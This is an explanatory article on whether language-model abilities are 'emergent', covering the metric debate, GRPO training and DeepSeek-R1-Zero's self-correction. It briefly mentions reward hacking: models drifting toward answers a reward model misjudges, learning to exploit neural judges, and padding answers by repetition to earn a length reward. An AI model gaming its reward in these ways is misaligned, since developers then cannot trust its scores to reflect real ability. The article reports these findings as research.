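# Emergent reasoning in large reasoning models, and how it bears on the emergent abilities of language models

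## What are emergent abilities and large reasoning models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. Loss falls so regularly as developers add parameters, text and computing power that they can forecast it for a model before building it. These regularities are called scaling laws. It is much harder to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do, such as whether it can add three-digit numbers, and the debate over "emergent abilities" began with this difference in predictability.

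*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), credits George Henry Lewes with coining the word "emergent" in 1877. The physicist Philip Anderson popularized the idea with his 1972 essay "More Is Different", on how large collections of simple parts come to have properties that the parts lack. In June 2022, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere applied the idea to language models. *Emergence* (2025), which traces the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of that paper.

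Large reasoning models are language models trained further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Companies began releasing them in late 2024. Scores in mathematics and coding rose a great deal, and some of the models began to revisit their own mistakes although nobody had given them worked examples of doing so. People called this emergent too, but it is far from clear that they meant the same thing by the word.

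### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a plot of score against scale, scores stay near random guessing up to a threshold, then rise steeply.

Calling an ability emergent involves two claims, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called sharpness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Sharpness means that the ability arrives all at once, and unpredictability means that it arrives at a scale nobody foresaw. Either can hold without the other. Water freezes suddenly but at a known temperature, while a share price can rise gradually for a year and still surprise forecasters.

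Addition is the standard example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports tests of eight models of different sizes on sums of random whole numbers. Each prompt held 50 solved examples (this is few-shot prompting), each test had 2,000 problems, and only the exact answer counted. These are the addition results for the four largest models:

| Parameters | 2-digit | 3-digit | 4-digit | 5-digit |
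|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

In the three-digit column, accuracy goes from about 1% to 8% to 80%. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' results would hardly have predicted the last figure. Memorised answers don't explain the increase. The developers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit sums and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests errors in calculation rather than recall. However, there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so nobody can tell from these results how steeply accuracy rises within that range.

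The most important example for reasoning models is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt, and the model imitates their format. Wei and colleagues report that this did not help small models, or made them worse, and that it beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 training operations, which at the time meant a model of roughly 100 billion parameters. Their definition of emergent abilities also covers techniques that help only above some scale.

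A less famous result in the same paper found a threshold more than a thousand times lower. When researchers trained models to write out intermediate results for eight-digit addition, instead of only showing them examples in a prompt, the written steps helped models with 40 million parameters or more. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because addition is easier than word problems, but the difference is a reason not to treat "about 100 billion" as a fact about reasoning in general. Wei and colleagues also write that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and that better data or better training can lower it.

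The paper's best evidence for unpredictability is a mistaken forecast by GPT-3's developers. On Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance level with one example in its prompt, even at full size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance without the redesign.

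### The metric argument

The alternative explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues is that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer needs L steps (or L tokens), and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy = p^L

For an answer of 20 steps this gives:

| Chance that one step is right (p) | Chance that all 20 are right (p^20) | Expected number of wrong steps |
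|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The numbers in the left column rise in modest increments, while those in the middle column rise sharply from almost zero. A researcher who plots only whole answers sees models go from failing the task to succeeding within a size or two, even though the number of wrong steps falls gradually.

The full argument assumes that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then p = e^(−loss), and accuracy on a whole answer of L tokens is p^L. These functions are all smooth, but when answers are long and model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the accuracy curve still looks like the published plots of emergence.

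The GPT-3 table fits this fairly well. Accuracy on longer sums starts rising at larger model sizes and rises less, as expected from p^L. If a three-digit sum were three independent digits (a crude assumption, since many of these sums have four digits and GPT-3 doesn't process numbers digit by digit), accuracies of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 21%, 44% and 93%. That is still a large gain, but it is no longer abrupt when spread over a 26-fold increase in model size.

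Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in several ways. They had four GPT-3-family models do two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same outputs with two metrics. Exact-match accuracy showed the jump, but token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, improved steadily. They then enlarged the test set and found that the small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. A test of 100 problems is too small to measure a success rate of one in a thousand.

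They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the 2022 examples came. At most 5 of the 39 metrics used there ever showed emergence, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the cases that an earlier annotator had marked by hand. Those two were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the option with the highest probability is correct. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they made an ability seem to emerge in small image networks. The networks got gradually better at reproducing pictures, but appeared to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers defined success as an error below some cutoff.

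This is strong evidence about a particular set of curves. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the experiments don't support a claim that broad. They support the much more careful statement in the paper's limitations section, that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages induced by researcher analyses" and that language models may well have others that are real.

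People also often need the whole answer to be right. A twenty-step proof with one false step is a false proof, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a model's chance p of getting each step right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it goes from failing most twenty-step tasks to completing most of them, which is a real change for its users. The metric argument explains this jump, but predicting it requires knowing how p will grow, and that takes a fine-grained score collected in advance. Wei and colleagues had such a score in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the correct answer was already rising in small models whose headline scores were flat, but they could not work out from this at what scale the headline scores would rise.

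### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and his co-authors also anticipated the objection. They replied first that all-or-nothing scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises from chance level, and second that emergence also appeared in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string. The LaMDA result somewhat weakens the second reply, because a multiple-choice grade is a step function even when the answer is one letter long.

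A more direct test came in 2024. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores for models at many points during their training on two collections of exam questions, the English-language MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. The researchers scored each point three ways: by accuracy, by the probability on the correct option, and by Brier score. If the metric argument covered everything, the second and third curves should have been smooth. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value and then turned. (The idea of a loss threshold in place of a size threshold comes from this work.)

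So the Brier score removed the jump for LaMDA but not here. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they involve different tasks, and one plots performance against model size while the other plots it against loss. But they do show that a continuous metric doesn't always remove the jump.

Continuous metrics can also mislead. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline that fits the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), while a model that is confidently wrong can score as badly as 2. As training makes the second model less confident, its score will improve smoothly to 0.75, even though at no point can the model tell which option is right.

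Some researchers have looked for jumps that no change of scoring could remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Its author calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It is one for that task, but the task is artificial, chosen because its solution needs a fixed number of operations one after another, and how many everyday abilities resemble it is an open question. Reasoning models can also get around a shortage of layers by writing down their steps, because each token of a written chain of thought goes back into the network for another pass through all its layers.

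*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and the divergence between probability distributions, and interprets them as a real reorganisation. The timing gives this interpretation some support, because one badly chosen metric can't cause simultaneous breaks in several different measures. However, word length and vocabulary are properties of the model's output, so they are weak evidence of what changed inside it. Other researchers have found that two training runs with different random seeds can end up on opposite sides of a jump.

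None of this has settled the dispute. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as sudden, then says in the next paragraph that the suddenness is contested.

### Why an accuracy curve may be the wrong evidence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both camps have been arguing over the wrong kind of data. All three belong to the Santa Fe Institute, which specialises in complex systems. In that field, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that we can predict what it will do from a simpler description, without tracking all its small parts. It has never meant a surprising jump. Their example is fluid dynamics. The flow of a litre of water comes from an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can predict it from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Finding such quantities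 is called coarse-graining.

On this view, emergence doesn't require an abrupt curve, since describing something as a fluid requires no discontinuity. An abrupt curve isn't sufficient either. A half-written computer program's performance may jump from zero to perfect when someone adds the final control loop, but no one would say that anything had emerged. So neither the smooth curve that Schaeffer's group found nor the steep one in Wei's charts settles whether an ability is emergent in this sense.

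Emergence is particularly hard to establish in language models. In a crystal or a gas, complicated order comes from simple parts that follow simple rules, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. Training a language model instead adjusts each of its parameters individually to fit a vast quantity of already structured human text, which they call "knowledge-in". Training may therefore have, in effect, programmed an impressive ability into the network piece by piece, with no simpler organisation behind it. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network for a compact mechanism that produces the ability.

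Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate at length: OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, although it had never been shown the board. Scale played no part in this. Krakauer and colleagues still do not call it a clear case. A later study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves was weak.

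The criterion is demanding, and a sceptic could object that it settles the argument by being so strict that almost no ability meets it. Berti and colleagues, who adopt it, turn it into three questions that an experimenter could answer for a given ability: whether a compact circuit (a small set of connected components in the network) tracks the ability, whether tampering with the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour well enough that one can ignore the individual weights. They note that nobody has done this work for most of the 137 abilities on a list that Wei drew up in 2022.

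A more serious objection is that the criterion answers a different question. A developer who fears that the next model will be able to do something dangerous wants to know whether a score will jump, and knowing whether an elegant internal description exists is of limited help with that. The physicists' usage is older and better defined, but the usage about sudden jumps in scores is still useful, so it would be sensible to use a different word for each.

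### Three senses of "emergent"

Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims about emergence in the literature into three types: sharp improvements with scale, capabilities that nobody specifically trained for, and internal models of the world. If we broaden the last type slightly, these give three senses of the word.

- In the scaling sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly, and without anyone having predicted it, as models grow. This is the sense of 2022, and the only one that the metric argument attacks.
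- In the training sense, a behaviour is emergent if it arises without anyone directly teaching it. It can arrive slowly and still count.
- In the mechanistic sense, something is emergent if a new and simpler mechanism has formed inside the network and explains the behaviour.

GPT-3's ability to add is a reasonable candidate for emergence in the scaling sense, unless the metric argument rules it out. It also qualifies in the training sense, because nobody set out to teach the model arithmetic. The evidence above doesn't show whether it qualifies in the mechanistic sense. OthelloGPT may qualify in the mechanistic sense, but the scaling sense doesn't apply to it.

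The training sense is the hardest of the three to define, because "directly teaching" is vague. A language model's training text contains plenty of solved sums and many passages where people write "wait, that's wrong" and start again. A model that does the same after reinforcement learning may have picked up the habit much earlier. Lu and colleagues raised an older version of this worry in 2024, when they argued that so-called emergent abilities came largely from instruction training and from larger models making better use of examples in the prompt. On that account, scale and training mostly make a model show what it can do. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably use an ability that it already had but rarely displayed.

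### From base model to reasoning model

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers train base models further before releasing them to the public, and for several years the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to score answers the way those people would, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model is the weak point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, stresses that it is a proxy fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and that a language model trained to score well can drift toward answers that the proxy scores incorrectly.

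Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The language model makes several attempts at each problem, each with its own chain of thought. For a mathematics question, the program might compare each final answer with a known numerical result. For a coding problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. Correct attempts receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. A parameter update then makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of incorrect attempts less likely, and the process repeats with new problems. In the simplest form of the method, nobody grades the intermediate steps or shows the model examples of good chains of thought.

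A large reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning of this kind, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Some developers first train the model on worked solutions. Others skip that stage, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025.

It is hard to tell a new ability from elicitation here because training can make rare successes common. Reinforcement learning of language models often includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Zhao derives the ideal solution for any reward: the best policy multiplies each possible answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If β = 0.1, this factor is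 about 22,000. The success rate on a problem then rises from 1% to more than 99%, or from one in a million to about 2%, but a rate of zero stays at zero.

Real training departs from this ideal because it uses a limited number of samples, its updates on one problem affect others, and some recipes omit the penalty. Still, the calculation shows that a model can go from nearly always failing a problem to nearly always solving it, using only solutions that it already had a low probability of producing before training.

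That is why researchers in this area don't stop at a model's success rate on one attempt. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves one particular problem with probability P on each independent try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

With P = 1%, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds about 63% of the time. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this probability over its problems. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single try, but with ten tries the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, pass@k at large k measures how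 many it can solve at all, and training can raise one without the other.

Pass@k can be misleading at very large k because it measures only whether a final answer is correct. When the answer is a small whole number, a model that guesses blindly will eventually get it right, even if its chain of thought is nonsense.

### Five earlier findings to test

The first round of the debate left five findings, some firmer than others, that research on reasoning models can now confirm or overturn.

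- Abilities can have a sudden onset. In 2022 the horizontal axis was the size or training compute of the model. Reinforcement learning adds another, the number of training steps, and a score could jump along one of them while it climbs gently along the other.
- The jump often depends on the metric. RLVR gives this finding a different character, because the all-or-nothing score is now part of the training. For a 20-step problem with p = 0.8, a batch of 16 attempts contains a correct one only about 17% of the time, and with p = 0.9 about 87% of the time. Below some level the model has almost no successes to learn from, and a little above it they are plentiful. All-or-nothing scoring might therefore cause a real jump in the ability, where earlier it only made one appear on a chart.
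- There may be a threshold of size or of training loss. Chain-of-thought prompting seemed to need about 100 billion parameters, but training on written steps had already worked at 40 million for addition.
- Prediction is poor. GPT-3's developers misread their own flat line, and even the smoother scores of 2022 did not reveal when the headline scores would start to move.
- A jump may reflect a reorganisation inside the network. This is the least tested of the five, since it calls for evidence from within the model, and the first round of the debate took place almost entirely on benchmark charts.

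## What appears when a model is trained to reason?

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first large reasoning model to attract wide attention. The company published o1's scores but not its training recipe. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 scored 83.3% and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, scored 13.4%, according to the survey by Berti and colleagues. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning models, gives average single-attempt success rates of 79.2% for a later version of o1 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The survey's higher figures are probably majority votes over many attempts. The gap between the two models is about 70 points in both sources.

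The survey credits such gains to two changes. Developers ran far more reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, and they let the model use more computing power on each question, which researchers often call thinking time. The scaling plots of 2022 had no axis for either change. A user can increase thinking time without changing the model's parameters, by letting the chain of thought run longer or by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. With the same parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 using single answers and 86.7% using a majority vote.

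DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025, which makes R1-Zero a much better case to study than o1.

### How GRPO updates the model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program marks every answer.
3. For each answer, the algorithm takes the reward r, subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / std.
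4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

If a smaller group has 8 answers and 2 are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The total positive advantage of the two right answers equals the total negative advantage of the six wrong ones in size, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

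If no answer is right, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. (The formula then divides zero by zero, and programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the result is zero.) The same happens if all the answers are right. For groups of 16, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
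| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone success on a hard problem therefore counts about fifteen times as much as a success on a problem the model nearly always solves, which is how training can make rare successes common.

Two mechanisms limit how much each update changes the model. The first deals with reused answers. Sampling is slow, so DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 consecutive updates. By the later updates, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. GRPO compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio has moved beyond a set range. The second mechanism is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.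 DeepSeek set its coefficient at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. In Zhao's formula, a coefficient of 0.001 would let the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty can't have held the model back much, and the practical limit was which answers the model happened to sample.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network instead of a group average. This network is trained to predict, from a partial answer, how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. The second network is also usually about as large as the model, and GRPO avoids the memory and computation it needs.

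This loop could encourage a model to check its work, even though no part of it refers to checking. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.9, so it answers correctly 12% of the time. If some of its answers also include checks that catch and repair half of the errors, each step in those answers ends up right with probability 0.95, and 36% of those answers are correct. Answers with checks are then about three times as likely to earn the reward, and GRPO makes everything in a rewarded answer more likely, including the words that begin a check. This example assumes that the checks work, but GRPO would also reinforce a habit that merely accompanies right answers.

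### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Training took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 processors, and DeepSeek puts the rental cost at $202,000.

AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. The 77.9% comes from the revised text, which *Nature* published in 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the first version's figure of 71.0%.

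The starting score matters as much as the final one. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success, so R1-Zero could learn from problems of that difficulty from the start. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, are similar. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 4 rose from about 78% to 95% and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on the hardest problems, but the model was already solving more than half of them early in the run.

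The model's responses also grew longer, and by the end it was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering. Length grew steadily until about step 8,200, when length and accuracy both jumped. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at that step, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and its paper attributes the jump to this change. Some chains of thought had probably been hitting the old limit before they reached an answer, though the curve alone might suggest a sudden new ability.

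To measure reflection, three experts listed words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the researchers counted them during training. The total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. This suggests more reflection, but the list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in all sorts of text, and longer answers have more room for every word on the list. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and considers it a distinct change in how the model reasons. That is hard to assess because the spikes came at around the time the length limit doubled.

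The phrase "aha moment" comes from a passage that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree equation, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers describe this as an aha moment for themselves as well. The passage is striking because nobody had shown the model how to reconsider its work. But the printed excerpt repeats the same first steps and ends before the model identifies any mistake, so it doesn't show that reconsidering helped.

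Later work uses the term "aha moment" more loosely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's chains of thought, takes it to mean the ability to reconsider earlier text, often marked by "wait" or "alternatively". A loose definition makes it hard to tell whether someone has reproduced the effect. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) compares four attempts, including its own, in models that also process images, and lists an aha moment for two of them. One success and one failure started from the same small model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, so either the details of training decide whether the behaviour appears, or the teams were looking for different things.

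R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which DeepSeek did not want. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model having learned mostly from text in those two languages and to the reward not discouraging switching. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward and stayed stable with it. Adding the reward barely changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores. Language mixing is as good an example of emergence in the training sense as self-correction is, since nobody taught the model to do either.

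### What DeepSeek asked for

The prompt described an assistant that reasons first and then gives the answer, with tags around each part. It contained nothing about checking, backtracking or trying other approaches. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

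The prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning and the format reward enforced this, so the model didn't invent the practice. Even when all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ if they differ in their use of the tags, and the update then teaches the model to format its output. The prompt and reward didn't specify how long to think or what to do along the way. The growth in length and the self-correction count as emergent in the training sense if "directly teaching" means an instruction, a reward or a worked example. They may not if it also covers the base model's training text, which DeepSeek says contained a significant amount of written-out reasoning.

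The claim applies to R1-Zero and much less to DeepSeek-R1, the product that most people used. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on samples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people, and then a language model, had rewritten in a natural, conversational style. R1 more often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek says it chose this style because users find it more engaging, and warns that these vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's first-person transcripts are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

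### Rewarding exploration as well as correctness

R1-Zero was one run on one very large model. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, tested whether rewarding correct answers would have the same effect on smaller ones. They compared it with a method they call Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play (RLSP), which adds a second reward for exploration:

reward = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × exploration

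The exploration part does not depend on whether the answer is right. In the simplest version, it is −C divided by the number of tokens, where C is a constant, so longer answers are penalized less. The benefit of extra length shrinks as answers get longer, so going from 100 to 200 tokens gains ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In another version, GPT-4o scores the answer for effort and creativity.

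With the correctness reward alone, search behaviour appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. The same model didn't develop it on coding problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't develop it on mathematics. Ye and colleagues report that when they added the length reward, all their models backtracked, checked their work and explored alternatives in both mathematics and coding.

One of the paper's examples is to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. After training on correctness alone, Llama miscounts the possibilities and answers 2/9. When trained with the length reward, it lists the ten possible endings, finds that five are divisible by 4, answers 1/2, and then confirms the result by other methods.

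One weakness of the comparison is that Ye and colleagues measured search by answer length. That is reasonable when only correctness is rewarded, but rewarding length inevitably makes answers longer. They acknowledge this and rely on sample transcripts as evidence of new behaviours. In many cases the models also earned the length reward by repeating themselves. Rewarding length evidently doesn't determine what a model writes, so backtracking still counts as a behaviour that nobody specified. Still, a length reward gives the model a stronger hint than R1-Zero had.

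The correctness-only runs may also have been biased against long answers. Ye and colleagues used PPO with a drift penalty on every token. The expected penalty per token is never negative, so it adds up over longer answers, and they describe the length reward partly as compensation for this. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same criticism of PPO. It also reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH when one setting, λ, had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. Ye and colleagues used 0.95. The apparent failure of the correctness reward may therefore be partly due to this version of PPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same algorithm lengthened Qwen's answers in mathematics, so the choice of base model clearly matters too.

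The accuracy gains should be read with the same care. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Llama improved from 50.6% to 73.4%, and the paper's abstract credits the 23 points to RLSP. But in the full method's first stage, the model imitates long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. That stage alone took Llama to 70.2%, so reinforcement learning added about 3 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct skipped the imitation stage and went from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, equivalent to solving seven problems instead of four. A difference that small could easily be partly due to chance.

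At an average budget of 8,192 tokens per problem, a majority vote over about 16 ordinary answers from the original Llama scored 61.8% on MATH-500, while the fully trained model scored 73.4%. A model seems to use tokens better in one long chain of thought, where it can revise earlier steps, than in many short independent ones. The comparison isn't quite fair to voting, though, because the original Llama had not been trained on the borrowed chains of thought.

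### Reliable steps first, planning second

While Ye and colleagues studied which reward brings out the behaviours, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, studied the order in which those behaviours develop. They divide the tokens of a chain of thought into planning tokens, which direct the argument ("let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which carry it out ("so we add 5 to both sides").

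Sorting the tokens by hand would be slow and subjective, so the researchers automated it. They took all phrases of three to five words from many successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, on the assumption that planning phrases are useful for many different problems and particular calculations are not. Tokens in these phrases count as planning, and all others count as execution. The method is crude, but removing a random 30% of the phrases did not change the pattern of results.

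They tracked both kinds during reinforcement learning on eight models, some of which also process images, and found two overlapping phases. Early on, the perplexity of the execution tokens (roughly, how unpredictable the model's own text is to it) drops sharply and then levels off, as the model becomes confident in its routine steps. After that, the variety of planning phrases increases, along with answer length and accuracy. They measure variety by the entropy of the phrases' frequencies, which is higher when the model spreads its use over many phrases. The variety of calculations that follow a given planning phrase hardly changes, so the model is varying how it approaches a problem rather than how it does the arithmetic.

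All-or-nothing marking makes this order plausible. On a long problem, making each step slightly more reliable greatly raises the chance of a right answer, as long as the approach is sound. Reducing careless errors is therefore the easiest way to improve early in training. Once those errors are rare, most remaining failures come from choosing a bad approach, which only better planning can fix. If so, a model that already calculates reliably should skip most of the first phase. Wang and colleagues found the phase short or absent in two of the stronger models, Qwen-4B-Instruct and MiMO-VL-Instruct.

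It is less certain that planning causes the later gains. Variety, length and accuracy all rise together, and a longer answer has room for more varied planning phrases whatever the reason for its length. Intervening is a better test. Wang and colleagues modified GRPO to give planning tokens a stronger learning signal, and Berti and colleagues cite an improvement of 6.1 points over ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. That is decent evidence that planning tokens are worth extra training, but it doesn't show that every model must go through the two phases in that order. Reviewers have nonetheless adopted the account quickly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites it as showing that such a hierarchy can emerge naturally, alongside methods in which researchers build one in by hand.

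Wang and colleagues explain aha moments as the point at which a model discovers a new strategy and starts to use it regularly. The late appearance of "wait" in R1-Zero fits this explanation, but they did not study that model. They trace planning itself to the human solutions in the base model's training text. On their account, a model rediscovers a way of organising an argument during reinforcement learning and starts to use it, so "emergent" in their title means at most that the behaviour emerges during training.

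Their results also complicate those of Ye and colleagues, who saw no growth in chain length when they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding correctness alone. Here, a Llama model of the same size was among those whose chains grew longer in the second phase. The two setups differ in several respects, so the comparison isn't clean, but it adds to the suspicion that the choice of algorithm affected Ye's result.

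### Do the benchmark scores show emergent abilities?

Berti and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from OpenAI's scores, which they take as strong evidence that the newer models have gained planning, self-reflection and strategic thinking as emergent abilities. Besides the AIME results, they cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which o3, the successor to o1, scored 88%, compared with about 13% for o1 and 5% for GPT-4o.

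The scores don't support this claim in the scaling sense of emergence, which the survey takes from Wei and colleagues. A scaling curve compares models that differ in size or training compute and are otherwise as alike as possible. GPT-4o and o1 differ in how OpenAI trained them and in how long they think, and outsiders don't know how their sizes compare. Two models' scores also can't show whether accuracy climbed steadily or jumped as OpenAI increased the amount of reinforcement learning. Such a gap doesn't require a larger model, since R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points while its number of parameters stayed fixed.

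The metric argument also applies, because a moderate improvement in per-step accuracy could produce most of the gap in AIME scores. If a problem took 20 independent steps, the scores of 9.3% and 79.2% would correspond to getting each step right about 89% and 99% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real problems vary in length and steps aren't independent when a model corrects its own mistakes.

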